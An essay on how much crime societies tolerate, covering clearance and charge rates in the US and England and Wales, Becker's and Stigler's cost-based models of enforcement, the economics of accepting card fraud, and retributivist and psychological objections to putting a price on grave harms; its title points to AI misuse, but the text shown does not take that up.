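# How much crime and harm societies tolerate, and what that means for the misuse of AI

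## What it means to tolerate a crime

Every state forbids theft, violence and deceit, but no state stops every offence or pursues every offender. Enforcement varies greatly from crime to crime. In the United States, police cleared about two thirds of the murders in 2025, which usually means that they arrested a suspect, charged them and turned them over to a court. In England and Wales, victims report fewer than a third of frauds, and the authorities judge only about 3.5% of reported cases suitable for a police investigation. Writers on crime disagree about why such gaps exist and whether they are acceptable. AI developers now face a similar question about the misuse of their models.

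The murder figure and the fraud figures measure different things. The murder figure, 66.5%, is the share of known murders that police count as solved. It comes from monthly FBI data that the crime analyst jasher (2026) set out in *Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century*. The fraud figures come from Skidmore (2025), in *A ‘victimless crime’?*, a report for the Police Foundation, a British think tank. They measure whether victims come forward and whether anyone starts to investigate, which are much earlier stages of a case. A fraud among the 3.5% may still end without a suspect. Comparing charge rates within one country is fairer, and the contrast remains. About 62% of the homicides that police in England and Wales recorded in the year to March 2026 had led to a charge when the Home Office published *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026). For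 fraud, the previous edition, *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*, shows fewer than one charge for every two hundred recorded offences.

Residual harm is the harm that still occurs despite the law, its enforcement and other safeguards. Fraud, for example, still had an economic and social cost of at least £14.4 billion in England and Wales in 2023–24, according to the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026). Some safeguards move harm to someone else without removing it. Victims lost money in roughly three million frauds in the year to March 2025 and got all of it back in 2.1 million of them, according to the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). The loss then falls on whoever pays the refund, often a bank.

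Under-enforcement is a lasting gap between what the law forbids and what authorities act on. A backlog that police clear within a year or two does not qualify. Near-zero tolerance is a policy of acting on every known case and permitting none, but cases can still occur under such a policy. Police in England and Wales set out to investigate every homicide they learn of, and they still recorded 512 in the year to June 2026.

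### Four meanings of tolerance

A society may tolerate an act by leaving it legal, by forbidding it but punishing it lightly, or by threatening a heavy penalty but seldom catching anyone. It may also put up with a large amount of residual harm, whatever its laws and policing. Knowing one of these facts about a society is little help in predicting the others.

Rape carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment in England and Wales, but courts rarely get the chance to impose it. Of the rapes that police recorded in the year to March 2026, only 3.4% had led to a charge when first counted. That figure will rise, because investigations that end in a charge take 438 days on average. The previous year's figure rose from 2.8% to 5.2% in twelve months. The Home Office attributes more than half of the latest year's outcomes to evidential difficulties, which include cases where the victim does not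 support further action, so the low charge rate does not mean that the police take rape lightly.

Cannabis possession is closer to the opposite case. Police in England and Wales can deal with it by giving a warning, without a court case or a fine. Officers almost always issue the warning as soon as the offence comes to their attention, according to the technical annex to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales*, and finding the drug usually means finding the person who holds it. The penalty is slight and immediate, but it reaches only people whom an officer happens to find. A pure example would be a toll camera that bills every driver who has not paid, because the penalty is trivial and almost no offender escapes it.

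Residual harm can also fall while enforcement stays negligible. Hacking and spreading computer viruses are crimes under the Computer Misuse Act. The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which asks a sample of residents about crimes they experienced in the past year, estimated about 1.8 million such incidents in the year to March 2017. By the year to June 2026 the ONS estimate was 817,000, a fall of more than half. Prosecution can hardly be the reason, since police closed only 61 of these cases with a charge in the year to March 2025, against 55,576 recorded offences. Better protection of accounts and devices is a likelier cause. Judged by the number of charges alone, computer misuse would be one of the most tolerated crimes in the country, even though there is now much less of it.

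### Where cases drop out

A case can end at several points between the offence and a conviction. Suppose offenders commit 1,000 offences of some kind in a year. The numbers below are invented.

| Stage | Cases left | Share of the previous stage | Share of all offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | 1,000 | – | 100% |
| Report | 400 | 40% | 40% |
| Record | 360 | 90% | 36% |
| Investigation | 180 | 50% | 18% |
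| Charge | 36 | 20% | 3.6% |
| Conviction | 27 | 75% | 2.7% |

The largest drop here, 600 cases, happens before the police learn of the offence. Some victims never notice it, and others tell someone other than the police. Doig, Levi and Luker (2025), in *Will the future policing of fraud be ‘a fundamental shift’*, cite a 2019 survey of fraud victims who had not gone to Action Fraud, then the national reporting centre. Of these, 40% had told a bank or another financial body, 23% thought another authority would pass the matter on, and 10% thought it too trivial to report.

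Police then decide whether a report amounts to a crime, and of which kind. The rules for this decision can change the statistics even when offenders do nothing differently. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified that a thief who uses or threatens force against shop staff commits a robbery. Some police forces had been recording these incidents as a theft and an assault. Recorded robberies of businesses rose from 15,546 to 29,669 in a year, and the Home Office thinks better recording may explain some of the rise.

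Police do not investigate every recorded offence. Until December 2025, when a new service replaced it, a central bureau screened recorded frauds and passed a case to a police force only if there was a viable lead. The rest received a separate code, "outcome 19". When police do investigate an offence, they often fail to identify a suspect or gather enough evidence. Of the offences against individual people or organisations that police recorded in the year to March 2026, they closed 41% without identifying a suspect and 39% because of evidential difficulties. Courts also acquit some of the people who are charged, but the Home Office still counts those offences as charged.

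In the invented example, the 27 convictions make up 2.7% of offences, 7.5% of recorded offences and 75% of charges. All three percentages are correct, so a writer can make the system look weak or effective by choosing which one to report.

The share of British fraud that is reported is probably closer to one in ten than one in three. Skidmore's "less than a third" comes from dividing 1.3 million recorded frauds by the 4.1 million that the crime survey estimated for 2024. But around three quarters of recorded frauds come from two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, which pass on cases in which a member firm was the victim, while the survey covers only people in private households. The two counts therefore only partly overlap. The Independent's coverage of Skidmore's report cited a survey estimate that about 14% of fraud reaches the police or Action Fraud. In the year to June 2026, the new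 service, Report Fraud, received 348,944 direct reports, about 8% of the 4.5 million frauds that the ONS estimated.

The 3.5% figure is the right order of magnitude, but it is not a stable rate. Skidmore took it from Doig and colleagues, who used data for 2020–21. The bureau had sent out just under 60,000 cases, and 60% of them were suitable for pursuing a suspect. Those suitable cases were a little over 3.5% of one official count of fraud and less than 1% of a later, larger one. More recent Home Office data put the share of recorded frauds that went to police forces at 2% in the year to March 2024 and 4% in the year after. Most of that increase came from London, where the Metropolitan Police received one very large case, so 2% may be closer to the usual level.

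### Clearance rates and charge rates

The clearance rate, an American measure, is the share of recorded offences that police close by arrest or by exceptional means. Police clear an offence by arrest when they have arrested at least one person, charged that person and turned them over to the court. The FBI counts offences, not people, so one arrest may clear several crimes, and several arrests may clear only one. To clear an offence by exceptional means, officers must have identified and located the offender, gathered enough evidence for a charge, and then met an obstacle outside their control that kept them from acting, according to *DC Index Violent Crime categories and non-fatal shootings*, a page by Washington, DC's Metropolitan Police Department. The offender's death is one such obstacle, and *Crime Index Offenses Cleared*, the FBI's account of clearances in 1998, lists the victim's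 refusal to cooperate with the prosecution as another.

The Home Office publishes a charge rate for England and Wales, the share of recorded offences that end in a charge or summons. Cases closed because the suspect died or the victim would not cooperate do not count as charges. Suppose that in 14 of the 180 investigations above the police could prove who did it, but the suspect had died or the victim would not cooperate. An American force would report 50 clearances out of 360 offences, or 14%. An English force with identical cases would report a charge rate of 10%. The difference could be large in practice, since police in England and Wales close about four in ten violent offences because the victim does not support action. The published figures do not show how many of these would meet the American conditions.

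The two rates also treat time differently. The American rate counts a clearance in the year police make it, even if the crime is years old. The English rate follows the offences of a single year and rises as investigations finish. For homicides recorded in the year to March 2023, it was 58.2% when first published and has since reached 77.6%. When crime falls quickly, the American rate can rise without any improvement in detectives' work, because they may clear about as many cases as before, some of them from earlier years. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates that murders fell by 18.1% in 2025. jasher regards the fall in murders as a major reason the clearance rate has recovered from about 50% in 2021 and 2022, along with a smaller share of killings by firearm, which are harder to solve.

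A high clearance rate may even reflect careless arrests. American police reported much higher clearance rates for murder in the 1960s than they do now, and jasher cites work by Philip Cook that attributes much of the decline to a rising standard of evidence for an arrest. The large gap between murder and fraud described at the opening still holds, but the exact difference between the two percentages isn't meaningful.

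### Four views of the gap

There are four competing views on tolerating crime. The first is that societies should reduce a crime only until the burden of preventing one more offence, in money, liberty and inconvenience, equals the harm that offence would do. The second is that some wrongs are so grave that expense is no excuse for letting them continue. The third is that enforcement reflects who has power, so it falls hardest on people who are weak and easy to see. The fourth is that a society should state publicly how much of a harm it will accept and hold its authorities to that level.

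The four views differ in whether they explain what authorities do, judge what they should do, or both. The view that enforcement follows power is an explanation, and a person could accept it while holding almost any opinion about what ought to happen. Refusing to trade and setting open limits are judgements about what authorities should do, and low charge rates do not refute either of them. Economists use balancing costs both to predict which offences police will leave alone and to defend leaving them alone. These two uses need separate evidence, since a police chief who drops a case because it is expensive may still have weighed the harm wrongly.

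Fraud shows why the explanations are hard to tell apart. The Home Office says that few cases are resolved because gangs operate from other countries, offenders are anonymous, and there is little tangible evidence such as camera footage. These obstacles make investigations expensive, which fits the first view well. But Skidmore found that the authorities select fraud cases by how viable an investigation looks, and that police have no common framework for ranking them by the harm to the victim. That counts against the idea that anyone is fully weighing the expense of investigation against the harm, because the harm does not enter into the choice of cases.

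## The view that crime should be reduced only while prevention costs less than the harm

Economists who write about crime usually start from the cost of preventing it. Prevention takes police, courts, prisons and the precautions of ordinary people, and each further offence tends to be harder to prevent than the one before. In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), Gary Becker made the modern case for weighing that cost against the harm crime does. He asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished", and admitted that this was a strange way to put the question.

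George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) that a society aims for as much compliance with its laws as it believes it can afford. He thought that enough police officers could identify almost every speeding driver, and he took the pursuit of the gang behind Britain's Great Train Robbery as evidence that few sane criminals would escape an unlimited effort. Authorities make that effort only for extremely important crimes because it is so expensive.

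### A worked example

In this invented example, offenders commit 1,000 offences of one kind in a year, and the authorities can spend up to £500,000 on preventing them, in steps of £100,000. The third column gives the marginal cost of prevention, which is the cost of preventing one more offence, counted here only in money.

| Outlay | Offences it prevents | Cost of each | Offences left | Harm avoided at £500 each | Harm avoided at £50,000 each |
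|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 | £250 | 600 | £200,000 | £20 million |
| Second | 250 | £400 | 350 | £125,000 | £12.5 million |
| Third | 150 | £667 | 200 | £75,000 | £7.5 million |
| Fourth | 80 | £1,250 | 120 | £40,000 | £4 million |
| Fifth | 40 | £2,500 | 80 | £20,000 | £2 million |

If each offence does £500 of harm, the authorities should stop after the second outlay, because the third costs £100,000 and avoids only £75,000 of harm. That leaves 350 offences. Their harm and the spending add up to £375,000, the lowest possible total. Making all five outlays would bring the total to £540,000, more than the £500,000 of harm if the authorities spent nothing.

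If each offence does £50,000 of harm, all five outlays are worth making and 80 offences remain. A sixth would be worth making if it prevented just three more. The same rule therefore leads to tolerance of a petty offence and close to zero tolerance of a grave one, without a separate principle for grave crimes. The remaining harm is still much larger in the grave case, at £4 million compared with £175,000 in the petty case.

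The rule applies to each additional outlay, so averages can mislead. Suppose each offence does £500 of harm, and four outlays prevent 880 offences for £400,000. The fourth outlay fails the rule because it costs £100,000 and prevents only £40,000 of harm, even though the average cost per offence prevented is about £455.

### Becker's formula

Becker adds two things to this picture: offenders respond to the risk of punishment, and punishment has costs of its own. He writes the total loss to society as

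L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b·p·f·O

- L is the loss that the authorities try to make as small as possible.
- O is the number of offences.
- D(O) is the net damage from those offences, meaning the harm to everyone else minus the gain to the offenders.
- p is the probability that an offence ends in a conviction.
- C(p, O) is the cost of catching and convicting offenders. It rises with the number of offences and with the share that the authorities solve.
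- f is the punishment for a convicted offence, expressed as the sum of money that would hurt the offender equally.
- b converts the offender's loss into society's loss. For a fine it is about zero, because someone else receives the money. For prison it is above one, because the prisoner loses income and freedom and taxpayers also pay for the guards.

The last term is the number of punished offences, p·O, multiplied by the social cost of each punishment, b·f. If there are 1,000 offences, each with a 10% chance of conviction, the courts punish 100 of them. If each offender would pay £20,000 to avoid the prison term (f) and b is 1.5, each punishment has a social cost of £30,000, and the total is £3 million.

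The authorities cannot set O directly. They choose p and f, and people decide whether to offend by comparing what they expect to gain from crime with what they could gain in other ways. If the authorities raise p a little, some people give up offending. Society then avoids the damage from those offences, the cost of handling the cases, and the cost of punishing them. On the other side, detection costs more, and the courts punish a larger share of the offences that still happen. L is at its lowest when the two sides are equal:

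(D′ + C′ + b·p·f) × N = Cₚ + b·f·O

Here D′ is the damage from one more offence and C′ is the cost of handling it. N is the number of offences that a small rise in p prevents, and Cₚ is the direct cost of that rise, both per unit of p. The first increases in p put off the people who are easiest to deter. Later increases deter fewer people but still cost money, so the two sides usually become equal while some offences remain. In Becker's model, the best number of offences is zero if catching, convicting and punishing people costs nothing and every offence causes more harm than the offender gains.

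The formula also gives two reasons why authorities might treat crimes differently. When an offence does more damage, the best p and f both rise and the best number of offences falls. The best p falls, and more offences remain, if detection is more expensive. Murder and cross-border fraud differ in both damage and detection costs, so the model predicts that authorities will treat them very differently.

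Becker offered some evidence from seven serious crimes in the United States. The more serious ones led to conviction more often and brought longer prison terms. He considered whether conviction rates might be higher for robbery and rape only because victims see the offender, which makes these crimes easier to solve. If so, the authorities should have set longer sentences for burglary and car theft to make up for the lower risk of conviction, but those sentences were shorter. This is modest support, because Becker ranked the crimes by presumed seriousness and warned that the conviction figures contained large errors.

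### Why not punish everything severely?

The model awkwardly implies that the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely heavily. If people care only about the average punishment, a 1% chance of a £10,000 fine deters them as well as a 10% chance of a £1,000 fine, and it requires far fewer detectives. Carr-Hill and Stern showed in *Theory and estimation in models of crime and its social control* that the model has no finite solution when punishment costs society nothing. They suggested that the penalties courts actually impose make sense only with some notion of retribution.

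Other economists looked for the answer in costs that the simplest version leaves out. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is extreme. He also thought that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty, and there is now much more evidence on this question. The law and economics scholars A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell pointed out in 1979 that a small chance of a ruinous fine is a heavy burden on people who dislike risk, which is a loss to society if their welfare counts. They later added that people may reject very severe penalties as unfair.

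Stigler argued that penalties must leave offenders a reason not to commit a worse crime, which economists call marginal deterrence. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Suppose a robber faces 20 years in prison whether or not he kills the only witness, with a 50% chance of conviction if the witness lives and 30% if not. His expected sentence is ten years if he spares the witness and six if he kills, so he has a reason to kill. If robbery alone carried five years, his expected sentence would be two and a half years if he spared the witness and still six if he killed. A legislature that wants few murders may therefore have to keep the penalty for robbery well below the maximum, even though a harsher one would deter some robberies.

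Stigler applied similar reasoning to wrongful convictions. Police could catch most guilty people if nobody minded how many innocent people they also charged. But people have less to lose by offending if a court may convict them anyway, so careless enforcement weakens deterrence as well as being unjust and expensive. Avoiding it involves letting some guilty people escape.

### From the rule to real budgets

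Stigler did not believe that enforcement agencies followed his rule. The US Federal Trade Commission reported that in the 1966 fiscal year it had inspected 12,625 plants and settled 213 cases over the labelling of furs and textiles. Nobody could tell from these figures whether it was doing too much enforcement or too little. Stigler also complained that agencies often take on many easy cases to improve their record. Under his rule, an agency would try to minimise the damage from offences plus the cost of enforcement, and would concentrate on frequent offenders and those who do the most damage.

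The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, reported that forged money cost the public about $1.66 million in the 1967 fiscal year. Stigler guessed that the agency had spent half of its $17 million budget on counterfeiting. Spending five times the loss was not necessarily wasteful, because there would have been more forged money without the spending. Stigler's test was whether one more dollar of enforcement would reduce the forged money in circulation by a dollar.

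In *Socially Optimal Crime and Punishment*, Ferraz and Soares (2022) tried to calculate the best level of property crime for the United States, using a model in which people decide throughout their lives whether to steal. They fitted it to data from 2004 on crime, earnings and prisons. American policy that year came very close to the lowest crime rate possible on its budget. The policy with the lowest total loss would have had 11.9% more crime, 11% less spending on public security, a smaller police force and longer sentences. It would have saved about $1 billion a year, or 1.6% of the welfare cost of crime. That gain is small given that the model leaves out wrongful convictions and the effort people make to avoid becoming victims. Counting that effort would raise the cost of crime and might remove the gain. The result is better evidence that policy was already near the model's optimum than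 that Americans should have accepted more theft.

The criminologist Aaron Chalfin (2024), in *Efficient justice*, also asks what the next dollar would achieve, but recommends nearly the opposite. In the studies he relies on, 10% more police officers reduce serious crime by 5–10%, while 10% more prisoners reduce it by only 1–2%. He would therefore put extra money into police before prisons. Part of the disagreement may be that Chalfin is mainly concerned with violence, and Ferraz and Soares with theft. People who accept the same rule can therefore disagree about whether a country needs more police or fewer.

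A small enforcement budget can also be deliberate. Stigler observed that legislators find it easier to cut an agency's funds than to change the law, so a public that no longer minds an offence can leave it illegal and fund little enforcement. This makes the theory hard to test, because neglect and a deliberate choice can produce the same budget.

### Payment-card fraud

Private firms decide how much card fraud to accept, and they can see the costs of fraud and of preventing it more clearly than a police force can. In his 2022 essay *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, Patrick McKenzie considers thieves who use stolen card numbers to buy goods or services, and he puts the worldwide cost at roughly $10 billion to $20 billion a year. In his later commentary *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, he credits the idea to Dan Davies, who wrote a book on financial fraud. Davies reasoned that nobody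 can check everything or nothing, so an economy has to choose how much to check, and that choice determines how much fraud there is.

The loss from a stolen credit card in the United States falls first on the cardholder. Regulation moves all but $50 of it to the bank that issued the card, and banks almost always waive the $50. The bank then recovers the money from the company that processes the seller's payments, and that company recovers it from the seller. Sellers usually bear the final loss and treat it as a business cost, like rent or wages. Honest customers still pay a share, because some fraud losses stay with the banks and McKenzie says that card interest partly covers them.

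The seller also decides how carefully to check each order, and this should depend on its profit margin. Suppose a software firm charges £50 for a product that costs £5 to supply. It earns £45 on an honest sale and loses £5 on a fraudulent one. A shop that buys a games console for £475 and sells it for £500 earns £25 on an honest sale and loses £475 on a fraudulent one. Suppose a new check stops one fraud for every honest buyer it turns away. For each fraud stopped, the software firm would be £40 worse off, because it gives up £45 to save £5, while the console shop would be £450 better off.

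In this simple case, an order is worth accepting whenever the probability of fraud is lower than the profit margin. (This ignores the fee sellers pay when a bank reverses a payment.) The software firm should accept an order with an 80% chance of fraud, while the console shop should refuse one with a 6% chance. Real firms would also consider other factors, but the arithmetic fits what McKenzie reports. Sellers of software, games and streaming often have margins above 90% and accept a level of fraud that a phone seller could not survive. Sellers of expensive hardware may hold every new customer's first order until an employee has spoken to the buyer.

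Each check inconveniences honest buyers. Asking for a billing address as well as a delivery address helps to catch thieves, but some buyers abandon the longer form. A shop that requires an account can learn which customers are reliable, but it loses people who only wanted to buy one thing. Some firms send a code to the buyer's phone or require a conversation with the fraud department. Requiring buyers to meet the seller in person would stop most foreign gangs, but also nearly all customers who live far away. A legitimate order that a seller wrongly blocks is a false positive, and its cost should be counted along with the cost of fraud.

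Firms can reduce this cost by checking only where the risk is high. According to McKenzie, Amazon asks customers to retype their full card number when they send an order to a new address. The site displays only the last four digits, so a thief who has broken into an account cannot easily send goods to himself. Customers who use their usual address never see the check. McKenzie describes how the industry works and gives few measurements. He did, however, spend years testing changes to payment forms for software companies, and found that even small obstacles reduced sales.

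McKenzie makes an exception for firms that spend "other people's risk budgets", and gives identity theft as an example. A lender that asks few questions gains customers, but when a thief borrows in someone else's name, part of the harm falls on a person who never dealt with the lender. In the United States, that person may wait about a year for a new Social Security number. Because the lender doesn't count all of this harm, the level of fraud that is best for the lender is higher than the level that is best for society. McKenzie thinks regulation has a role here. It could put most of the loss on whoever decides how much to check, as the card rules do with sellers.

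McKenzie extends the argument to taxes and public benefits, where it is harder to show that anyone chose the level of fraud. In spring 2020 the US government lent money to businesses so they could keep paying staff. McKenzie argues that it was right to pay out in the first week if identity checks would have taken twelve weeks, and that the country in effect intended the fraud that followed. He mentions a government estimate of $200 billion for fraud across the pandemic programmes, and earlier estimates in the tens of billions. Speed may well have been worth a lot of fraud. But he concedes that few people in Congress would say they intended it, and a loss that officials never estimated in advance could have been far above or below the best level. We can't use the theory to tell good policy from bad if it counts every outcome as a choice.

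### Whose gains and losses count?

Becker's measure of net damage, D(O), subtracts offenders' gains from the harm they do. Read literally, this means that a thief who takes £100 does no net damage, because the thief gains what the victim loses. Becker replied that thieves use up time and equipment and risk prison. When many people compete to steal, the time, equipment and risk they put in will be worth about as much as they expect to take, so the amount stolen is a reasonable first estimate of the waste.

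Stigler was dissatisfied with this treatment of gains because he saw no evidence that society values what people get from murder, rape or arson. But there is still a case for leaving some crime even if offenders' gains are not counted. Louis Kaplow, in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, considered acts that society would like to deter completely, such as tax evasion, and found that deterring everyone often costs more than it is worth. The worked example above also gives offenders' gains no weight. Ferraz and Soares tried leaving out part of criminals' welfare too, and the best policy did not involve more police spending than in 2004 in any of their variants.

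The gains matter more in business regulation. Some economists think that certain agreements between competitors benefit the public, while others think all such agreements do harm. Becker proposed fining firms an amount equal to the harm. Firms would then give up any agreement that did more harm than it earned them and keep the rest, and the court would not need to decide which economists were right. This makes sense for price agreements, but few people would want to let anyone commit assault who was willing to pay the fine.

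A more serious difficulty is that Becker's formula adds everyone's losses together, so a total of £175,000 counts the same whether 350 people lose £500 each or 35 people each lose that amount ten times. McDonald's *Crime and Punishment* (1987) reworks the model so that victims, offenders and other citizens can carry different weights. If the victims in the worked example are poor and the authorities count each £500 loss as £1,000, the third outlay becomes worthwhile and the remaining offences fall from 350 to 200. Economists can take concern for victims into account this way, but somebody has to choose the weights.

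Becker hoped to compensate victims through fines, but most offenders never pay one. If 2.7% of offences lead to a conviction, as in the invented figures used earlier, each convicted offender would have to pay about £18,500 for fines to cover the average harm of £500 per offence. Few petty thieves have that much money. Becker accepted that courts must use prison or other punishments when offenders cannot pay, but prison does not compensate victims.

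Prevention can also burden some people more than others. McKenzie describes an American pharmacy chain that locked up its most frequently stolen products. One was a hair product popular with Black customers, while similar products for other customers stayed on open shelves. After a public outcry, the chain decided to accept slightly more theft. A calculation that included only stolen stock and lost sales would have left out the unequal treatment that customers objected to.

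Poverty can also change how offenders respond to deterrence. In the standard model, which comes from Polinsky and Shavell, stronger deterrence always reduces crime. In *Optimal Deterrence, Inequality and the Jean-Valjean Effect* (2023), W. Bentley MacLeod starts from this model and considers someone who steals to meet basic needs. A greater risk of punishment lowers the effective return on each hour of theft, so this person may steal more to reach the same income. The cheapest policy then combines punishment with payments to people in need. This result assumes that the person can choose only between crime and leisure, and a realistic chance of legal work would weaken it. But the result shows that an economist can support spending to relieve poverty purely because it reduces the total cost of crime.

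### What is a harm worth?

In the worked example, the authorities should stop after two outlays if an offence does between £400 and £667 of harm. A third outlay becomes worthwhile above £667, a fourth above £1,250 and a fifth above £2,500. Someone who puts the harm of a petty offence at £700 rather than £500, perhaps because victims also lose sleep, would therefore support a third outlay. For the grave offence the exact estimate hardly matters, since £50,000 and £5 million both justify every outlay available. The rule is least reliable for offences of middling seriousness, where people disagree most about whether the police are doing enough.

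The prices put on crimes can also be badly wrong. The American estimates that Becker reproduced for 1965 put crimes against persons at $815 million and crimes against property at nearly five times as much. They included a murder victim's lost earnings but no value for life itself, and Becker warned that such figures might greatly understate the damage. By a more recent estimate that Chalfin cites, murders make up 0.2% of the serious crimes in the main US count but 25% of the harm. On that estimate, cutting murder by a fifth would remove 5% of the harm from these crimes. Governments now publish prices for many types of crime, but these also depend on what officials decide to include.

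Becker took the harm of each act as given, assuming that people agreed about it, and worked out the best policy from there. He acknowledged that people often disagree, and gave gambling and abortion as examples. In defence of his approach, he argued that courts already put a monetary value on personal injuries in civil cases, and that their errors should shrink with experience.

Some people object that no sum could make up for a murder or a rape. Becker said the objection had obvious merit, but he treated it as a case where the harm exceeds what the offender can pay, so prison has to supplement the fine. Someone who thinks a life has no price could accept that answer about how to punish and still reject the formula, because it requires a numerical value for D(O).

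## The view that some wrongs may not be traded against cost

Becker needed a number for the harm of each offence. Some philosophers deny that any such number could settle how many murders a government should allow. They accept that prevention costs money and that some people will always kill, but they reject treating a grave wrong as acceptable in exchange for something else, such as lower taxes. They argue partly from what wrongdoers deserve and partly from what a state declares when it punishes them.

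### What wrongdoers deserve

Retributivists believe that criminals deserve punishment in proportion to the seriousness of their crimes. Michael Moore, a leading retributivist in American legal philosophy, thinks this gives the state a duty to punish as well as a right. *The Intrinsic Good of Justice* quotes him as writing that "punishing the guilty achieves something good", namely justice, and that any other benefit is irrelevant.

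A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* supports him. In it, a man has committed a serious crime but is no longer dangerous, and officials could fake his sentence so well that it would deter others as much as a real one. Many people still feel he should serve the real sentence. If they are right, a calculation that counts only future harm leaves out a reason to punish.

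Retributivists disagree about whether the state owes punishment to victims. The legal scholar Michael Cahill notes in *Retributive Justice in the Real World* (2007) that Immanuel Kant called the failure to punish the greatest wrong a state can do to its citizens. The legal scholar George Fletcher thinks that a criminal trial exists to "stand by the victim", and that officials who let criminals go unpunished share in the evil of impunity. Moore replied that retributive theory must ignore victims, because the duty to punish comes from what the offender deserves. His view seems to imply that someone who kills a person without family or friends deserves as much punishment as someone who kills a much-loved parent.

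The philosopher Antony Duff sees punishment as a way of communicating with the offender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment*, which Duff co-wrote, describes punishment as "both burdensome and reprobative", meaning that it is supposed to hurt and to convey blame. A £50 parking fee and a £50 parking fine cost a driver the same, but only the fine implies that the driver did something wrong. Becker's plan to fine firms the exact amount of the harm they do would make fines more like fees.

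### What a state declares when it punishes

Joel Feinberg developed this idea in *The Expressive Function of Punishment*. Primoratz (1989) explains in *Punishment as Language* that Feinberg thought punishment does four things beyond deterring or reforming people. By punishing an offender, the state disavows the crime, refuses to go along with it, upholds the law that was broken, and clears anyone else who might have been suspected. Feinberg called the refusal "symbolic nonacquiescence". If a country's law allowed a husband to kill his wife's lover, the state would be going along with every such killing, even if they were extremely rare.

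Jean Hampton connected this more closely to the victim. *The New Revenge and the Old Retribution* summarises her view that punishment should put right an "affront to a victim's value or dignity". A mugger who takes £50 also treats the victim as someone who doesn't count, and repaying the money makes up only for the financial loss. By punishing the mugger, the state denies that the victim counts for less.

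This is why holders of the view object to a quota of murders. A minister who forecasts about 500 homicides for next year, roughly the current number in England and Wales, wrongs nobody. But if the minister announces that the country will accept 500 homicides because preventing them would cost more than it is worth, the state has consented in advance to the deaths of 500 people, although nobody yet knows who they are. Each killer treats a victim's life as a means to his own ends, and the state has agreed to let it be used to save other people money. The victims' families could not complain that the authorities had failed if the total stayed within the limit.

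If the number of murders were the same under the forecast and the quota, an economist who follows Becker would see no difference between them, unless announcing the quota upset people or encouraged killers. For Feinberg and Hampton, the announcement is wrong in itself, and its efficiency does not justify it, because the people who gain from the saving are not the people who die.

### The hospital administrator

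Psychologists have tested how people react when someone puts a price on a life. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that nobody may weigh it against ordinary goods. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one life against another.

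In the first experiment, students from campus political groups judged ordinary purchases, such as buying a house or hiring a lawyer, and purchases that were illegal at the time, such as buying votes, human organs or the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the illegal ones. Conservatives, liberals and socialists all objected to the illegal purchases, but libertarians hardly minded them. Only 12 libertarians took part, though their answers suggest that people who accept markets almost everywhere do not share the taboo.

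In the second experiment, each of the 228 participants read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who manages health care at a large hospital. In half of the versions, Robert could spend $1 million to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a new liver, or keep the money for other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. In the other half, he had one liver for two dying boys, Johnny and a six-year-old. The versions also differed in whether Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly or found it very difficult and took a long time, and in whether he saved Johnny.

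Participants rated the decision on seven-point scales, including how immoral, unfair, foolish and disgusting it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a single measure of outrage. They also asked whether Robert should lose his job, whether he deserved punishment, and whether the participant would end a friendship with him over the decision. Finally, they asked whether participants would volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation.

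Johnny's fate mattered a great deal when the alternative was money. Outrage averaged 5.41 if Robert kept the $1 million and 2.45 if he saved the boy. When the alternative was another child, it was about 3.8 whichever boy he saved. The effect of deliberation depended on what he was weighing:

| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he decided slowly |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life or money | 3.23 | 4.48 |
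| One child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Long deliberation improved participants' opinion of Robert when he was choosing between two children, but lowered it when he was choosing between a child and money. Outrage was lowest across all versions, at 1.51, when he quickly chose to save Johnny rather than keep the money. It rose to about 3.4 when he saved Johnny after long thought, and was highest, at 5.71, when he thought for a long time and kept the money. People who had read about a choice between life and money were also more willing to help the organ campaign. Tetlock and colleagues call this moral cleansing and suggest that merely thinking about such a trade-off makes people want to reaffirm their values.

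The experiment has two weaknesses. The slow decisions were also the difficult ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of Robert's slowness from the effect of his doubt. The story also mentioned equipment and doctors but not the patients they might save. If participants had read that the $1 million would save two other children, the choice would have become a tragic one, and they might have respected Robert for thinking about it.

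### An insight or a rule that misfires?

Those who hold this view can take these reactions as evidence that most people recognise a real moral limit. A parent who worked out a selling price for a child would have failed as a parent even if the child was never sold. Robert's long hesitation might be a smaller failure of the same kind.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) is more suspicious, arguing that people rely on moral heuristics, simple rules that usually work but sometimes lead to serious mistakes. He imagines a car company that rejects a $100 million safety improvement because it would save only four lives and the company spends at most $10 million per life. People tend to condemn such a company more harshly than one that exposes its customers to a risk without calculating costs and benefits. Sunstein thinks they are applying the rule that nobody should knowingly cause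 a death. That rule works well for someone playing a sport, but a government that followed it could never build a highway, because it knows that some people will die on any new one.

The wording can also make equivalent choices look different. Suppose one company knows its product will kill ten of its ten million customers, while another knows its product gives each of its ten million customers a one-in-a-million risk of death. The expected number of deaths is ten in both cases. Sunstein predicted that people would punish the first company more severely, though he had not tested this.

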